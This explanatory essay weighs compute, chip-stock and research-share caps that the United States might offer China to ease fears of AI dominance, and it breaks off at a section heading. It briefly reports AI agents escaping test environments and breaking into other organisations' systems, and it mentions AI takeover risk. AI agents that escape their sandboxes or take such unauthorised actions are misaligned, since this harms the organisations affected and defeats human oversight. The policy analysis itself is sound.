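# Compute and capability caps offered to reassure a rival that fears AI dominance

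## What is being offered, and what does the rival fear?

A cap on artificial intelligence is an upper limit on the computing power that a state and its companies may use to train a model, the number of AI chips they may hold, or the capabilities their models may have. Two states can agree on a cap, or one can adopt it alone. One possible purpose is to reassure a rival that fears domination. The state that leads in AI limits itself and usually expects limits on the rival in return. In nearly all writing on the subject, the leader is the United States and the rival is China, although the same reasoning applies to any such pair. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 2026), the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands wrote that if Washington is thinking of pausing or pacing its own AI, it also has to get serious about securing restraint from Beijing.

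As of early December 2026, no such cap is in force between the United States and China. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wrote in July that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now", and diplomacy this autumn has not produced one. Since 2022, Washington has instead limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which is nearly the opposite kind of restriction because it constrains the follower rather than the leader. Beijing would see any American offer of self-restraint in light of those limits.

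### Two fears

Fear of dominance is the fear that a rival's AI will let it coerce or defeat you. It assumes that the AI will obey its owners. Fear of losing control is the fear that advanced AI will escape everyone's control, including its builders'. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, lists incidents that gave this second fear some basis. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of several other organizations.

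Beijing can read what Americans hope to do with a lead in AI, because they publish it. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that the nation ahead in deploying computing power would hold "critical leverage" over the rules for its use, and that American leadership could crowd out China's sphere of technological influence. The AI company Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage. Anthropic's argument also rests on a fear of dominance, since it describes a future in which authoritarian governments shape the rules and automate repression. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported for the *New York Times* that both countries see the race as decisive for the military, technological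 and economic upper hand. These sources are all American, and Chinese planners who read them may reach different conclusions.

The two fears call for different remedies. A state that fears losing control of AI wants development to slow, or to stop short of dangerous systems, and has little reason to care who is ahead. A state that fears being dominated cares about the gap between itself and the other state. It could accept very fast progress as long as the other state made no more progress than it did, but that is about the worst outcome for a state that fears losing control.

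A freeze, meaning a rule that both sides stop where they are, eases the fear of losing control of AI, since nobody builds the next and less predictable system. But it also keeps the existing gap, so a follower that hoped to catch up loses the chance. Beijing might accept a freeze if it worries mostly about runaway AI, but if it worries mostly about American power, a freeze would make its position permanently worse.

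Slowing research while AI use goes on has a similar defect. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research (research on the most capable models of the day) below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack estimates that if Chinese models then drew level, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China across its economy and armed forces, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and outnumber China everywhere else. Parrack offers that figure to reassure American readers, but to a Chinese reader it describes the dominance that China fears.

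### What a cap would count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks models and hardware, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ (21 trillion trillion) FLOP. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative.

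Chip stock measures capacity by counting all the AI chips that a state and its companies hold, however they use them. Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows the usual method, which divides a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. China bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with export rules, and these equal only about 224,000 H100s. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory bandwidth, and the H20 has so much of it that it may well beat the H100 at serving a finished model to users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and that one million would let a laboratory do dozens of GPT-4-size training runs at once.

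Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, it would have halved four times in the 32 months from GPT-4's release to November 2025, and a model as good as GPT-4 would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a sixteenth of the original. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that month, is consistent with this trend. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Better training methods may not account for all of that difference, since a "thinking" model also uses extra computation each time it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

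Diffusion is the spread of methods and capabilities from leader to follower through publication, copying, theft or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. CNAS puts the gap between them at a little more than four months. CNAS also says many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or talk at Silicon Valley parties.

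### The lead in chips

The United States holds two leads over China, which people often confuse. One is in chip stocks, where Parrack put the ratio at about 9 to 1 on October 29, 2026. In an estimate published two days earlier, which appears in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Dan Wang also gave a factor of about seven on November 12, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

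ChinaTalk's estimate is more favorable to China, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million. Even if Americans could use all the remaining chips, which they cannot, their advantage would be only about 6 to 1. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would put the ratio anywhere from about 10 to 1 down to 3 to 1.

Most of the disagreement is about China's compute. Estimates of the American share are close even when they measure different things. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Estimates for China depend heavily on whether they count chips in the country or chips that its companies can use. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for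 China includes over a million in foreign data centers, many of them in Southeast Asia, which Chinese firms use through the cloud. A count by location would assign those chips to other countries.

Smuggling also makes the figures uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. It also puts documented smuggling, nearly 300,000, at about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. China's domestic stock could therefore have been about 1.5 to 2.8 million at the end of 2025, and the upper figure would cut the American advantage nearly in half. A ratio of 7 or 9 to 1 is a fair central estimate, but this uncertainty makes it a poor basis for a treaty that needs a number for each side.

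New production is more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

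American export policy can greatly change how much more AI computing power the United States gains than China. In October 2025 the think tank IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington instead approved sales of the B30A, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, IFP estimated that the United States would gain less than four times as much.

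### The lead in months

The other lead is in capability, which analysts usually measure by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025. More recent figures are similar. Volz and Metz gave the usual Western estimate as around six months in September 2026. Wang wrote in November of a gap of six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on November 27 that it could reach nine. These estimates may not be independent, since writers on the subject read one another.

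Epoch AI reported a lower number in May 2026. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, but "open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories, because OpenAI has released open weights and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 is harder to reconcile with these findings. According to MeriTalk, the Index put the top American model just 2.7% ahead in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Caixin Global (2026) summarized the same report as finding that the gap had "largely closed". Part of the conflict comes from measuring the gap in percent rather than months. The four-month gap in Epoch AI's open-weight comparison equals 8 points on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores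 150, so a difference of about 5% in score can amount to a third of a year. But Epoch AI also finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, which contradicts the Index's account of traded leads whatever the units, so the two groups are evidently measuring different things.

The same set of scores can yield several estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out that models are released weeks or months apart, and that a follower's model rarely matches an earlier one exactly. Comparing it with the nearest model above or below misstates the gap, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results. The amount of progress made in a month also changes. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a steady seven-month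 lead would have meant a much wider gap in ability in 2025 than in 2023.

### Why the two leads move apart

Chips are physical goods, so the ratio changes with factories, export licenses and smuggling routes. Capability can also spread as knowledge, which can be copied in ways a data center can't. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, described Chinese laboratories closing in on American models with less compute by being more efficient. US agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but the analysts in the article thought this was only part of the explanation. Parrack goes further and calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" as long as China could acquire much of it overnight through distillation or by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

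Building one good model takes a small part of a large country's chips. If a million H100-equivalents can support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's, a state with two or three million can support many runs like Kimi K2 Thinking's, which was a fifth as large. A follower with a ninth of the leader's chips therefore need not be years behind in its best model. The shortage does more to limit how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of the finished model it can deploy.

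The lead in chips may widen the lead in capability. CNAS expected in 2025 that the capability gap would grow if technical trends held and export controls remained effective. Parrack, who argues that the chip lead allows Washington to exercise restraint, describes one way this could happen. As AI systems do more of the research, having more chips would make research faster. Parrack roughly estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would work about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A rival that expects this has reason to fear the chip lead even when its models have almost caught up, and a promise about the next training run would do little to reassure it.

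## How would limits on training runs and chip stocks work?

A state can limit the size of each training run, the number of chips it holds, or the share of its computing power it uses for research on better models. These limits restrict different uses of the same hardware, so a rival that fears one use may gain little from a limit on another.

The two limits also use different units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. A run limit is set in FLOP, while a stock limit is set in FLOP per second because an H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. The paper's examples from regulatory proposals are 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Even at half its peak speed, it would reach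 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days, so a state could stay within the cluster limit and still break the run limit.

### The size of one training run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty built around a limit on training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They worry mainly about losing control of AI, but the United States and China would lead the coalition under identical limits, so the draft also gives some idea of what a limit on training runs would do for a rival that fears dominance.

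Under the draft, every member would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are open-weight and nobody can recall the copies, but governments can still try to stop anyone from improving them much. A technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The same body could make exceptions for work it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

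Before a run in the monitored range could begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The requirement that both agree may do more than the ban to reassure a rival that fears dominance, because it would let Beijing veto any American run of that size and Washington veto any Chinese one.

Scher and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because it is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms, and it leaves some margin for better algorithms. The limit is slightly lower than the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The table combines their estimates with Epoch AI's.

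| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | about 4 |

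A leading model of 2026 that used no more compute than Grok 4 would also exceed the limit by a factor of 500. The Chinese models in the table exceed it by a factor of three or four. The leader would therefore have to change its current practice far more than its rival would. Above all, it could no longer use its superior hardware to train a bigger model than anyone else can. If both sides kept to the limit, the rival could stop worrying that the leader would put most of its chips into one enormous run and produce a model far beyond any other.

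The United States would, however, keep the models it already has. Companies could go on running existing versions of services such as ChatGPT, while China could not legally train a model on the scale of Grok 4. China also could not do much to upgrade a weaker model, since the 10²³ FLOP allowed is a five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but a Chinese negotiator could read the same clauses as preserving that lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place.

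A limit on the size of each training run also does little to restrict the total amount of computing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents could complete about 85 runs of the maximum size every day, and nine million could complete about 770. A laboratory could train many variants of a model and keep whatever worked best. As Parrack argues, a larger stock of chips also allows more experiments and more deployment. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem through its approvals and a ban on research into better algorithms, in addition to a run limit.

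Spare chips can also make up for some of the missing training. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a shift of compute from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to inference, or running the finished model. A model that works longer on each question often answers better. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) tested how far this weakens the MIRI thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of words), about 14 times the 111,300 that models with ten times the training compute needed to reach the same score. The paper gives this ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts do not support the higher figure.

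Extra inference compute can only partly replace training compute. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores flattened as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. On SciCode, a programming test, gpt-oss-120B gained about five times as much from each extra token as a smaller model from the same family trained with a ninth of the compute. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore still hold back performance on the hardest tasks, which are probably the ones a rival fears most.

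Ruiloba Portilla worries more about a second possibility that Ord raised. A developer could have a model work at great length on many problems and then train a successor of similar size on the best answers. Each training run would stay small, and most of the computation would go into producing the data. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes self-play but does not mention data that a developer generates beforehand, although the list of approved techniques would cover data generation methods. The evidence that laboratories do this at scale is indirect. The cost of running one standard set of tests fell about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce, but outsiders cannot see what the laboratories do with it.

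### The total number of chips

Experiments, inference and deployment all need chips, so a cap on a country's total chip stock limits all three. This cap best addresses the fear that a rival will have many more AI workers and soldiers. But it is expensive for the leader, because the same chips serve paying customers, and a country that stops adding chips gives up much of the economic growth it expects from AI.

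A limit on chip stocks alone would still let a state use all its chips for one training run. With a million H100-equivalents, it could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, 17 times the estimate for Grok 4. Its customers would lose service during the run, but a government intent on breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the cap, might accept that. To prevent both overwhelming deployment and one giant run, negotiators would need to limit chip stocks and training runs.

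The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, without setting a fixed national total. The allowance would cover replacing old chips and modest growth for approved uses, but not stockpiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas, along with a global registry of chips.

Most of the MIRI chip rules concern where the chips are. Any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden run over many small clusters. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place or were connected by fast links or a shared job, so three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and bring them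 into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they were, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose a 16-chip threshold to fit their limits on training runs. At the speed they assume, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the amount of compute at which runs are monitored, and two years to reach the amount at which they are banned. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters this small would be hard to find, and inspection might be the weakest part of the rule.

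Negotiators would also have to decide whose chips count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. The MIRI rules assign chips to countries by jurisdiction, so chips rented by Chinese companies in Southeast Asia would appear on other countries' registers. A national cap counted the same way would not limit renting abroad unless the host countries had caps too.

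A limit that named only the leading laboratories would probably miss more than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of it at the end of 2025, and that the laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest was probably in cloud services, recommendation systems and other businesses. A state could turn some of that to military use or to a secret training run.

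### The share of compute spent on research

Regulators could instead set rules for how companies use their chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed this for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). In their example, each company would spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training the next model. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. A company would have little reason to pursue capability breakthroughs in that share if its competitors could read about them. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust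 the percentages.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offered a simpler version in November, with a 15% cap on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable regime.

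To measure the shares, a company would log every job on its chips, convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Anything that makes models more capable would count toward the cap, even if it also made them safer. An independent auditor would check the published totals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on research needs figures like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody watches. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that auditors who took extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be at 21%, and two states that distrust each other could find that margin too wide.

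Under this limit, the leader slows down but keeps all its chips. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises service to customers from 19% to 51%. Like any slowdown that spares deployment, this would do more to ease a fear of losing control of AI than a fear of dominance, since the leader's compute for deployment would nearly triple. The leader might also stay ahead in research compute. A country with nine times its rival's chips would still have about twice the rival's research compute if it spent 15% of its compute on research and the rival spent 64%.

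It also matters where the compute for safety comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged, but in one of Gan's baseline cases it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast safety research yields results, which nobody knows. If they are roughly right, a leader worried only about accidents could get most of the safety benefit without slowing its capabilities research, and this would not ease its rival's fear of dominance.

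Under IFP's proposal, companies would move resources from risky automated AI research into deployment or safer research only after the risky research had crossed a threshold for severe risk. The leader would give up nothing at first, which makes the proposal easier for it to accept but does little to reassure a worried rival until the threshold is crossed.

Lifland and colleagues think their domestic tools are promising for an international agreement too, with some changes, and they want such an agreement to replace domestic limits as early as possible. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the agreement they have in mind, in a scenario where governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The largest change is that all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. In the domestic version, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues count it as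 an advantage that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Under the international agreement, the leader would give up its advantage in methods as well as some of its speed, which addresses the fear of dominance in a way that a percentage limit on compute cannot. States in the scenario also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each could wreck the other's data centers if the deal broke down.

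### Freezing, moving or destroying chips

A limit on chips reassures a rival only for as long as the limit would take to undo. A freeze on using chips is the quickest limit to undo. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. If a government left the agreement, it could turn them back on almost at once.

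Moving chips into declared facilities does not lengthen that time much, since the government would still have working chips in working data centers. But the other side would know where the chips were and could watch and disable them more easily. The draft would also require 14 days' notice before any transfer, to make it harder to scatter the chips again.

Controls built into the chips could make a freeze harder to break. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that enforces a ceiling on FLOP, and offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless its owner obtains a new license. They concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use. The MIRI draft allows its executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, to deactivate chips remotely. But the council acts by consensus, so a state in breach could block an order to switch off its own chips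 unless the rule had an exception.

Destroying chips is the hardest limit to reverse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a country that keeps its chips might break out of the agreement too quickly for others to stop it. If members dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. Under their draft, even broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so a state could not reduce its recorded stock just by reporting chips as broken.

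Destroying chips achieves much less if the factories keep running. The United States could replace its losses far faster than China because Nvidia makes so much more AI compute than Huawei, so equal destruction could leave China further behind within a year or two. Halting production would also shrink chip stocks, though more slowly, because AI chips typically last only a few years. A halt would be easier to check than destruction because, according to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from a single family of processes at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which probably runs them in only two or three plants.

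## Why would a leading state accept a smaller lead?

A cap takes away part of the leader's existing advantage, so the reasons for offering one have to outweigh what a lead is worth. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States might lock in a capability lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on American models. China would then not match what American laboratories released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects a state to deploy new capabilities, such as finding software flaws or steering drone swarms, within weeks, so a year's head start could matter a great deal.

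Anthropic also argues that a narrow lead is bad for safety, because companies with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. It says safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict, but anyone who proposes a cap to an American president will still have to answer the argument.

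### An attack before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that expects to be dominated may strike first, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected great powers to threaten one another's most ambitious AI projects with covert sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that sabotage is feasible. They argued that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If they are right, a lead large enough to be decisive could provoke an attack, and a leading state might cap its progress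 to stay below that point.

Americans now discuss such attacks openly. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a September CNAS report that raised the possibility of bombing Chinese data centers to stop China from being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work. According to a *South China Morning Post* story reposted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify a strike, while considering the risk of a general war. Since Americans can plan strikes on China even though it is behind, Chinese officers can presumably plan strikes on the United States because it is ahead.

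The likelihood of an attack depends largely on what the rival's leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. A RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, put the odds highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable benefit from being first. Chinese leaders may not expect any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Beijing as content to trail by a year or two while it uses AI in factories, robots and drones, because most Chinese decision-makers do not believe in superintelligence. That account rests mostly on private conversations. If it is accurate, a cap would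 protect the leading state against an attack driven by a fear that its rival doesn't yet have.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI could be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. In a disarming first strike, an enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt, without a rehearsal. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random or smuggle small warheads into the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and far fewer warheads, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that AGI's likely military effects justify neither an intensive arms race nor a preemptive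 attack.

Fearon's argument weakens the case for both a cap and a big lead. A rival with secure nuclear forces has less reason to attack, and a leading state facing those forces has less to gain from being ahead. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly believes the other side is about to disarm them could still start a war. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive through reassurance or rewards, which is the category a cap falls into.

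Critics of MAIM also question whether the threat of sabotage would persuade a leader to hold back. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having an enemy wreck it, so it might as well carry on. This objection is stronger against a complete halt than against a cap, because a state that caps its program keeps it running at a lower level and so gives up less than it would lose in an attack.

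A government with poor information about a rival's progress may also strike too early. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to see how far a rival's AI had advanced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe in *Against racing to AGI* how a government could fire missiles at a data center it wrongly believed was training the most advanced system yet, and so risk nuclear escalation. A cap would reduce this danger if it came with inspections, but not if the leader merely announced it.

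One alternative to a cap is AGI Rideout, a strategy described by RAND in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and develops ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without restricting the pace of AI progress. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see hardened AI facilities as a drastic escalation, a sign that their owner is preparing to race ahead whatever anyone else does.

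### Winning without control

A state may also accept a smaller lead because it fears that the winner of the race will be unable to control the result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model of this choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate. The first to reach it receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the greater risk of disaster.

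A country that accelerates while the other does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, before subtracting c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If c is less than 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If c is more than 2, restraint is stable because neither gains by abandoning it alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

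A high c is not enough to stop a race that has already begun, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still incurs c and is also less likely to win. In this model, then, fear of losing control gives a country a reason to sign a joint cap, but never to adopt one alone. The model also treats the countries as equals. A leader that would probably win at either speed gains less from a sprint, so it should be more willing than its rival to accept a slowdown that leaves its chances unchanged. It would be less willing to accept a cap that let the rival catch up.

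Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with the payoffs supporters of racing seem to assume: 3 each if both countries hold back, 2 each if both race, and, if only one races, 4 for the racer and 0 for the other. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance and because a state can't dominate anyone with an AI it doesn't control. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

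In the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign, racing is as good for a state as restraint if its rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. They reply that the rival's choice is not fixed, since a country that refrains from racing makes its opponent less likely to race, and deterrence and cooperation can lower the odds further. A cap would have to make the rival less likely to race, and for that the rival must believe in it.

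### A lead that leaks away

A leading state gives up little by accepting a smaller lead if it was about to lose that lead anyway, for instance because a rival could steal its models. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a common scale for AI security has five levels, and only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to raise them to level four. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

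Distillation takes longer than stealing a model, but it doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts on American services and collect the models' answers in bulk. It cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that described the practice as a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. Anthropic's own models are among those copied, so it has direct knowledge of the problem but also a grievance.

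Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a follower that trails by six months and draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader's methods. Gan derived that share, which nobody has measured, by assuming that the follower would take 12 months, twice its current lag, to catch a leader that stopped. If most of the follower's progress does come from copying, a leader that slows down also slows its rival, because it produces less new research for the rival to copy.

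Leaks are also a reason to improve security before offering anything. Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months depends on stopping distillation and closing off illicit access to chips. If that worked, the lead would be worth more, and the United States would give up more by accepting a cap. Parrack sees a slower pace as a chance to protect American laboratories against espionage, which makes the slowdown easier to justify in Washington. It would appeal less to Beijing, because the United States could end up with a smaller lead that was much harder to erode.

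Another argument for keeping the lead modest is that it would avoid alarming China. Astral Codex Ten describes a version used to defend chip exports. If the American lead grew too large, the argument goes, Beijing might make chip independence its first priority and catch up sooner. The essay dismisses this as too clever, since it means keeping the lead small now to make it bigger later, but notes that anyone who accepts it can't oppose AI safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink the lead.

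### Slower research with the chips intact

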